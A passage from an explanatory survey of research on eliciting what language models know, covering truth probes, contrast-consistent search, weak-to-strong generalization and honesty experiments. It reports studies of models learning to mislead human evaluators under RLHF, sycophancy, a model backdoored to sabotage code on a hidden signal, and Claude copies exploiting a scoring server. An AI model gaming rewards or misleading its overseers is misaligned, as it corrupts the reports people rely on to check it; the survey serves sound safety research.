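where θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher adjusts θ and b until p(x) is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for statements labelled false. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Researchers often call θ a "truth direction", because moving the activations along it raises the probe's score.

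If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that separates the true ones from the false ones. The probe is too simple to compute much, so the network must have computed most of this information. But the network may not use the information when it answers questions, and the information may only correlate with truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. To check whether the network uses the information, researchers can change the activations along θ and see whether the model's answers change. They can also try the probe on different kinds of statement to check whether it tracks something that only correlates with truth.

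Probes trained to judge truthfulness on one task have often failed on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports widespread failures of this kind in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The more similar two probes' directions were, the better they did on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59.

Negation can even make a probe rank false statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from the fourth layer, but on the negated versions of those facts their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was near 0, an almost complete reversal. Perhaps the early layers represent only the association between "Paris" and "France", which would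 make "Paris is not in France" look true. Probes in the middle layers handled negation.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes such inconsistency to the models, and finds that simple probes are good enough when a model represents truth distinctly. If that is right, some networks have no single representation of truth for a reporter to read. A translator would then be longer, because it would need separate instructions for different subjects. A simulator might need them too, since a network's representations of human belief may be just as scattered.

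### Searching for knowledge without labels

A probe trained on people's labels has the same problem as a reporter, because the labels reflect what people believe even when they are wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

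CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

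The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. The trained probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) exceeds 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

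Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. UnifiedQA's activations therefore still held information that its answers no longer expressed, as direct translation requires.

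But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the loss equally well, so a low loss does not show that the probe has found knowledge. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. Which property the probe finds therefore depends on inductive bias, as does which reporter training produces when two fit the same labels.

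Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and looked for probes that could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word instead. They then described an expert called Alice, whose answers everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion of hers to each review. CCS and two simpler methods detected Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was favourable.

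A subtler prompt gave examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. It did not state her opinion of the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

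These results matter for the human simulator because a sensible person's beliefs are consistent too. Someone who thinks the diamond is in the vault does not also think it is gone, so a reporter that simulates her would pass any test of negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS, since a simulated person's beliefs would also pass stricter consistency tests. Collin Burns had replied to this worry in 2022 that only a few features would pass, so a developer could list them and find the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

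The experiments are weaker evidence about belief than they first appear. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film-review test may only detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt. That explanation does not work for the company test, but about half of the CCS probes in that test did find the truth. A probe trained on correct labels also did well in all their experiments, so the truth could be read from the network. However, those labels contradicted Alice on about half the reviews, so training pushed the probe to ignore her opinion. A developer who has labels only for questions that people answer correctly would have no such contradictions to train on.

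Later attempts have not removed the difficulty. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair but accepts that once the most salient feature is removed, the next most salient may still not be knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) extends the criticism to methods that train a model on easy questions and then have it answer hard ones, which is close to how ARC's baseline trains a reporter. In one test, the methods had to judge whether political claims were factually correct. All but one gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their correctness.

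### Truth and belief in the same network

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of both what is true and what a character believes. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. In the other, "the pitcher contains almond milk" is true in the story but false according to Noor.

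The researchers gave such stories and statements to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained two probes on each of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. One probe predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether the main character would think so. The probes predicted the truth accurately from many heads, but could not predict the character's belief from most heads. They did predict the belief with over 80 per cent accuracy from a group of heads in the middle layers, and they could predict both from some heads.

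This model represented truth and human belief separately, and truth was readable in more places. If networks rely on whatever is easiest to read, as they did in the experiments with colours and shapes, a reporter trained on this model would be more likely to report what the model knows.

The model's answers were consistent with this. When a character had missed the crucial event, the model correctly chose what she believed from two options only 33 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It usually gave the true state of affairs as her belief. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the model's activations in the direction that marks a statement as believed by the character but false in fact. Accuracy on these stories rose to 66 per cent, while accuracy on stories where the character had seen everything fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Shifts in random directions had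 almost no effect, and neither did a shift along the direction for the character's belief alone, possibly because the signal for the truth overpowered it.

The network therefore uses these representations, and a modest change to them can move its answers from fact towards belief. Fine-tuning might make a similar change, which gives some support to Christiano's view that a simulator needs few extra bits once a network has a model of people.

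Truth may not always be easier to read than belief. GPT-4 answered 98 per cent of the same kind of question correctly without any pushing, so stronger models keep better track of false beliefs. Noor's belief is also easy to work out, because the story says whether she saw the swap. But a network predicting what a labeller will believe about a complicated plan has to know what the labeller understands and tends to overlook.

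*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines what real people in past eras believed. One probe separates claims an era believed from claims it considered false. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's. If the network had represented those beliefs merely as a weaker form of truth, the two directions should have been similar.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) examines how models internally represent sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. It compares agreement about facts with agreement about opinions. Gemma-3-12B-IT represented the two in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. A sycophancy detector built from opinions might therefore catch false answers about facts in Gemma but miss them in Llama.

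A useful further test would vary how much the person in the prompt knows. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses prompts that present a speaker as a beginner or as more advanced in a subject, sometimes in the first person and sometimes in the third. A feature that represents what that person would believe should change with their expertise, while a feature that represents the truth should stay the same.

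### Models trained to be wrong for one speaker

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created the nearest laboratory version of the choice between reporters. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 21 + 34 = 65. Bob stands for people whose mistakes follow a pattern that the model has learned.

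The researchers trained probes only on prompts that named Alice. On those prompts, the truth and the model's upcoming answer agree, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either one. They then tested the probes on prompts that named Bob, where the two differ. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked the model's upcoming answer.

To measure success, Mallen and colleagues set a floor, the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the AUROC of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

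(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap when it moved from Alice's prompts to Bob's. In a stricter test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. The share recovered was larger for more capable models.

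This result supports the optimistic view. The labels did not determine whether the learner would track the truth, but a simple learner mostly did so, even on questions harder than any it had trained on. However, fine-tuning had already taught each model to work out the correct answers for Alice, and nobody can give a predictor that training on questions to which people don't know the answers. Bob's rules are also much simpler than a real labeller's judgement, and a network could represent them without modelling a person.

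The choice of layer also matters. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on ordinary test questions. A developer can apply this rule without knowing any hard answers, but it relies on the observation that late layers are the ones that copy the output, which might not hold in a different network. Probes can also succeed by luck. Some with random weights separated Bob's true and false statements reasonably well once the researchers had settled which end of the scale meant "true".

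CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap in the stricter test, but only 15 per cent when it trained on all the questions, which it can do because it needs no labels. Its advantage was that it rarely switched from tracking the truth to tracking the model's output, so a probe that did well on Alice's easy questions tended to do well on Bob's hard ones. Even this advantage was fragile, since in Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67 per cent of the gap when every prompt had the same wording and none of it when the wording varied.

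A developer who cannot read the truth from a network may still be able to tell when to distrust its answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the typical outputs of probes in all the layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual patterns. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without using any examples of Bob.

### Models that describe activations in words

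A probe answers one fixed question, whereas ARC's reporter has to answer any. The models in *Activation Oracles* come closer to that. The researchers take an activation v from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the prompt, giving

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling makes the added part as large as the original. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Is this statement true?" The oracles trained on about a million examples, which included classification questions of this kind and the task of predicting the words before or after the activation.

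In one test, the model under study had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the secret was an instruction in encoded text, and the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent.

But a good answer may come from the describer's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). On a standard benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency, LIT with Llama 3.1 8B as the describer got 64 per cent right from the activations. An untrained copy of the model got the same score from the text alone. With another model, the text alone did better. The researchers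 also trained a network to reconstruct the original text from the activations. On most questions, a model that saw only the reconstruction did about as well as LIT.

A describer can therefore do well by recovering the text and working out its own answer to the question. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* warned about this kind of reporter, which reasons from the predictor's inputs and ignores the predictor's conclusions.

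Li and colleagues tested whether the describer's answers came from its own training or from the model under study. They invented people and trained only the model under study on facts about them. LIT identified a person's country 72 per cent of the time when the facts fitted what one might guess from the names, 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and never when the countries were made up. The researchers then trained only the describer on the facts. LIT should have scored zero in this test if it reported only what the model under study had learned, but it scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the kind of fact.

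*Activation Oracles* includes a version of this test with shuffled facts, in which the prompt contained only a person's name and the oracle had never seen the facts. The oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for untrained models, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent. The oracles therefore read some information from the other model, but they missed most of it, since the open models themselves could answer over 80 per cent of open-ended questions about the same people. The facts may not all have been present in the activations, because the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

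The oracles are also poorly calibrated and often guess wrong. Because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they might be reconstructing the text. It also finds problems in the standard training data, and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers at once. Even an oracle without these problems would have learned what "Is this statement true?" means from statements that somebody had already checked.

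### The truths tested are ones people know

A researcher needs the right answers to score a probe. Mallen and colleagues say it isn't practical to run probing experiments where human experts struggle, because researchers couldn't measure success. Farquhar and colleagues say nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as distinct from what we think it knows.

A direction that researchers label "truth" could therefore represent what well-informed people believe. If truth and informed belief differ on a fraction d of the test questions, a probe's accuracy at predicting truth can differ from its accuracy at predicting informed belief by at most d. If d is 1 per cent in a test of 1,000 questions, only ten questions could be used to tell which of the two the probe detects.

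The Noor and Bob experiments distinguish the truth from one person's mistake. But the readers of Noor's story know about the almond milk, and the researchers know that 21 + 34 is 55, so a reporter that simulated the best-informed person available would pass both tests. ARC's harder cases involve this kind of reporter. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against networks simulating an ignorant labeller than against them simulating an expert one.

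*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a task that is harder for people to judge, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time. A method that used no human labels raised a pretrained model's accuracy to 80 per cent, the same as training on the correct answers. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did worse. The model evidently had information that these annotators lacked, and their labels failed to bring it out.

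The correct answers were still on record, and there are better judges of authorship than the five annotators. The method also depended on the model already having a prominent concept of what the researchers wanted. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It might have just as much difficulty eliciting a predictor's knowledge of a form of tampering that no person has described, even if the predictor used that knowledge in every forecast.

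## Whether networks copy the mistakes of those who label their data

Even if a network represents the truth separately from what people believe, flawed labels might train it to report the belief. Researchers at OpenAI studied this by replacing the human labellers with a small language model and training larger models on its labels. The larger models were more accurate than the labels, though they also copied some of the small model's mistakes. When the researchers made those mistakes very easy to predict, the larger models were barely more accurate than the labels.

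### A weak model teaches a strong one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on the correct labels for half of a dataset, and used its predictions to label the other half. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could do, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct labels.

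They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

In one of their experiments, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled photographs with 56.6 per cent accuracy. A student built on a stronger network reached 64.2 per cent after training on those labels, while the same network trained on correct labels reached 74.9 per cent. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42 per cent. A student that copied AlexNet perfectly would score 0 per cent, and one that matched the network trained on correct labels would score 100 per cent.

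Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts on different tasks.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Training a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one |
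| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Fine-tuning the student on the answers first, without the preferences |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions and less of it on chess. The poor result on chatbot answers is the most worrying for developers, because they train chatbots with models that predict human preferences. But the "correct" labels in that task were people's preferences, so the task measures how well a student recovers human judgement from a weak model's version of it, not whether the student can get the facts right where human judgement is wrong.

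### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues also counted how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and its student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of those shared answers can be correct, so the student must share at least ten of the supervisor's mistakes. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was high on every kind of task and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

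Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This is surprising, because the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels and training rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data. If so, the result supports the optimists, because it may be easier for a network that has already learned a task well to do the task than to predict how a worse network would do it.

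The confidence loss reduces copying further by giving the student some of its own predictions as labels. Let f be the student's probability that a statement is true, w the supervisor's, and r the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, r),

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target, and α sets how much the student's own view counts. This has the same effect as training the student towards the single target (1 − α)w + αr. If the supervisor gives a statement a 10 per cent chance of being true, the student leans towards "true", and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775. So training strengthens the student's answer even though the label contradicts it.

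With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. In a few cases the student agreed with the truth more than with its training labels. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Because it strengthens the student's existing tendencies, it would help a network that tends to report the truth but could entrench the error in one that tends to repeat what people believe.

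Burns and colleagues tried standard ways of making a network prefer simpler or smaller changes, including stronger weight decay, randomly switching off units during training, and restricting how the parameters could change. They found no significant improvement, but note that such methods might matter more when the student fits its supervisor's labels well.

In 2026, researchers reported a much higher score on chat data with two small open models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, then worked on the problem for another five days and reached 0.97. But the copies could submit their methods to an evaluation server, and computing a PGR requires correct answers, which a developer whose network knows more than any person does not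 have. Anthropic also acknowledges that the copies exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production".

### When the supervisor is easy to predict

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may understate how much of a problem imitation will be. Their student networks had never been trained to predict the outputs of small language models. Future networks will probably predict very well what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text as current ones do, so they might copy human errors more readily.

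"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tests an extreme case of copying by stating the supervisor's label in every prompt: "I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same with "incorrect". The student could then reproduce every label by repeating the stated opinion. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046, from about 0.8.

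This is what we should expect if networks rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to read. The supervisor's stated opinion matched every training label, including the wrong ones, so it predicted the labels better than the truth did. Real labellers' opinions are not printed in the prompt like this, so a network would usually have to work out what a person would conclude. The experiment shows that easy imitation can remove the benefit of a stronger student, but we still need to know how easy people are to imitate.

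Burns and colleagues also worry about the students' pretraining text, which probably included questions much like the test questions, along with human answers. Knowledge that nobody has written down may be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this because the stronger network had never trained on image labels, but it still tested the network on photographs that people can identify.

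### Mistakes the student already shares

A student can also agree with a wrong label without copying it, if the student would have made the same mistake anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these shared mistakes matter.

Their measure of similarity is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

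Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. Students improved more when they had been less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35. Most of the apparent effect may therefore come from differences in accuracy, and the researchers say they have not established causation.

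On average, the students started at 75.1 per cent accuracy, and their supervisors were at 79.2. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students to 82.5, while correct labels would have raised them to 86.3. On these averages, the students recovered about 46 per cent of the gap between 79.2 and 86.3. The most informative questions are those that a supervisor got wrong but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got right. The students answered 72 per cent of these correctly. Each question had only two possible answers, so they gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28 per cent.

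The students also learned things from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy trained on correct labels got wrong, the students were right 42 per cent of the time. So we can't treat the whole improvement as knowledge that the student already had and only needed to report.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

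Mistakes that a network shares with its labelers matter for any plan in which AI systems label data for more capable ones, because the more capable system is unlikely to correct them. They also make it harder to detect networks that simulate human judgement, because a network that repeats a common human mistake may have absorbed it from human text instead of predicting that a human would make it.

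### Training on approval

When a network learns from labels, the labels are fixed before training starts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead judge the network's answers. A "reward model" learns to predict their judgements. Further training makes the network produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so the network can raise its score by changing which mistakes it makes.

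Suppose a network gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and graders accept 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It gets 54 + 12 = 66 approvals. If it learned to argue for its wrong answers well enough that graders accepted 70 per cent of them, it would get 82 approvals without getting any more answers right. To gain as much by being right, it would have to correct 27 of its 40 mistakes. If the questions are hard, learning to argue for wrong answers may be easier than correcting them.

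Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of the same kind of argument and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest available tests, imitating how people in a pilot study had checked code.

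They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Every question had a known correct answer, and every program had a full set of tests. After RLHF, the models' accuracy barely improved, but the evaluators approved more of their outputs.

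| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

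In one case the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when they failed more of the full set of tests than before. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

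These figures are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They argued that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, which may explain much of the result. After correcting the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a network an incentive to mislead people. But Wen and colleagues' results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading on this scale.

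The evidence for sycophancy is better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found people comparing chatbot answers were more likely to prefer ones that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

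*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an older test by Laban and colleagues, in which ten models changed an average of 46 per cent of their answers across seven classification tasks when asked "are you sure?". But sycophancy is hard to measure consistently, because scores change substantially when a user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and benchmarks often rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against human opinion. We therefore can't infer from scores on different benchmarks whether newer models are more or less sycophantic.

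Unlike a human simulator, a sycophantic model also follows the user's opinion rather than its labellers', so it may give two users opposite answers to the same question. A developer can detect this by changing the opinion in the prompt, but that test would not detect a human simulator.

### Whether the networks withhold what they know

The strongest evidence of a gap between a network's knowledge and its answers comes from a less prominent part of the OpenAI work. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned student models on a weak supervisor's labels, then used correct labels to train probes on the students' activations. These probes were 78 per cent accurate, compared with 72 per cent for probes on the same models before fine-tuning, and noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers. Fine-tuning on flawed labels therefore made correct answers easier to extract from the students' activations,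 even though the students still gave some of the supervisor's wrong answers.

The activations held information that the answers left out, which meets one condition for a human simulator. But the probes needed correct labels to find it, and nothing in the experiment indicates that the network used it to recognise its answers as false. A similar doubt applies to the 28 per cent of questions on which Goel and colleagues' students followed their supervisors. A copy of the student answered those questions correctly only after training on correct labels, and that training may have taught it something new.

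The experiment by Wen and colleagues provides even less evidence about whether models withhold knowledge, whether or not its main result holds up. A model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer because it does not know which answer is right. The researchers tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected faulty code written by a model trained to sabotage programs when given a hidden signal. The probe did little better than chance on their own model. Either the model did not represent its programs as wrong, or it did so in a way the probe could not detect.

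A sycophantic model that gives the right answer and then drops it when challenged without any argument had the right answer available. But the 46 per cent figure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. An unsure model might also reasonably treat "are you sure?" as a hint that it has made a mistake.

### Which mistakes, after how much training

Burns and colleagues compared two kinds of labelling error in a simplified experiment with science questions. The supervisor was a probe on some of a model's internal features, and the student was a probe on all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was only slightly more accurate than those labels. When the researchers instead used correct labels with some flipped at random to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than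 its labels.

They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to a supervisor's labels. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had filtered out the random flips but learned to imitate the supervisor, including its errors. Pessimists predict this pattern, although this student could imitate its supervisor unusually well because it contained the supervisor's exact features.

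The kind of error also affected how soon larger models copied it. When the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, the larger models learned the mistakes very quickly. When the labels contained a weak model's natural errors, the larger models often grew more accurate at first and only later began to copy the errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

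The student could copy its supervisor's errors without seeing any example twice. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferences between chatbot answers often started to fall well before the end of one pass through the data. It must have been learning a pattern in the errors, not just memorising individual labels. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but the researchers needed correct answers to find that moment. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on new examples gave only about a third of that gain.

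Theoretical work gives similar advice about how long to train. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training for too long on weak labels. In the setting studied in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the truth however many labels it gets. This agrees with the bit-count for label errors, which favours the simulator once the dataset is large enough.

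Most methods that researchers now propose try to identify which labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors and data that share a misleading pattern, and recommends retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) has the student learn when to trust its supervisor, and cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise a student's learning when later data differ from its training data. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60 per cent accurate, but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 per cent.

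Human labellers make mistakes of all these kinds. With enough data, a network should average out their random slips, but it may pick up a simple habit, such as approving long answers, within a single pass through the data. Mistakes that come from not understanding a subject are most like a weak model's errors, which student networks copied only in part and often only later in training. A network that predicts people well could copy the labellers' misunderstandings sooner, and a developer without correct answers to check against would not see its accuracy start to fall.

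## Whether honest answers extend to questions people cannot check

If people label only the questions they can check, and make no mistakes, the labels fit a direct translator and a human simulator equally well. Researchers can find out which one a network has become, if either, only by asking it questions that the training left out. Christiano's translation experiment, proposed in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, would do this with a language model that answers questions in English about French sentences. With a textbook and a dictionary, its developers can check what it says about grammar and the literal meanings of words, but not what it says about tone.

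| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Not trained |

The experiment tests whether a model trained on the other cells also learns the last one without being trained on it. Christiano took the idea from a talk by the machine-learning researcher John Schulman, who suggested that generalisation may be more likely when it means filling in a missing cell of such a grid. Bilingual speakers would score the answers about tone. Because tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same skill, one trained with that skill and one without it.

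People can judge the middle row without knowing French. Asked whether a writer is angry or sad, a model might reply that "en colère" means "angry", and anyone can see that this doesn't answer the question. A reply that a certain word suggests sadness is at least the right kind of answer. Rewarding plausible answers about tone therefore eliminates models that don't address the question, but leaves both those that answer truthfully and those that make up plausible answers. Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without this extra training. He was much more hopeful with it, though he thought the odds of a strong positive result were only about even.

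He deliberately used only a few columns, though networks generalise better from a thousand kinds of example than from three. In the case he cares about, the columns would be questions that people can answer quickly, those that need careful thought, those that careful people get wrong unless they do a very thorough analysis, and those that people never get right. A developer could train the network to answer all but the last kind accurately, so it would have few comparable jumps to learn from.

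A wrong answer in the empty cell can have several causes. Suppose a French sentence sarcastically calls someone a genius. A person with only a dictionary would say that the writer admires that person, so a human simulator would give that answer too. So would a model that can't detect French sarcasm, or one that had learned to report the literal meaning of the words whatever the question. To rule out ignorance, researchers would have to check whether the model's predictions of the next sentence reflect the sarcasm.

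Christiano expected models like GPT-3 to fail in mundane ways, and thought those failures would be worth studying in their own right. If existing models did well, he would see the "instrumental policy" of telling people what they want to hear as the main remaining reason for pessimism about generalisation. If they learned to bluff convincingly without becoming honest, he thought this would be a real challenge to the most optimistic views. He was also sceptical of anyone who conceded that existing models failed but expected future ones to succeed just because they were smarter. The experiment uses subjects that the model already understands, so a lack of intelligence would not explain failure well.

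### From easy questions to hard ones

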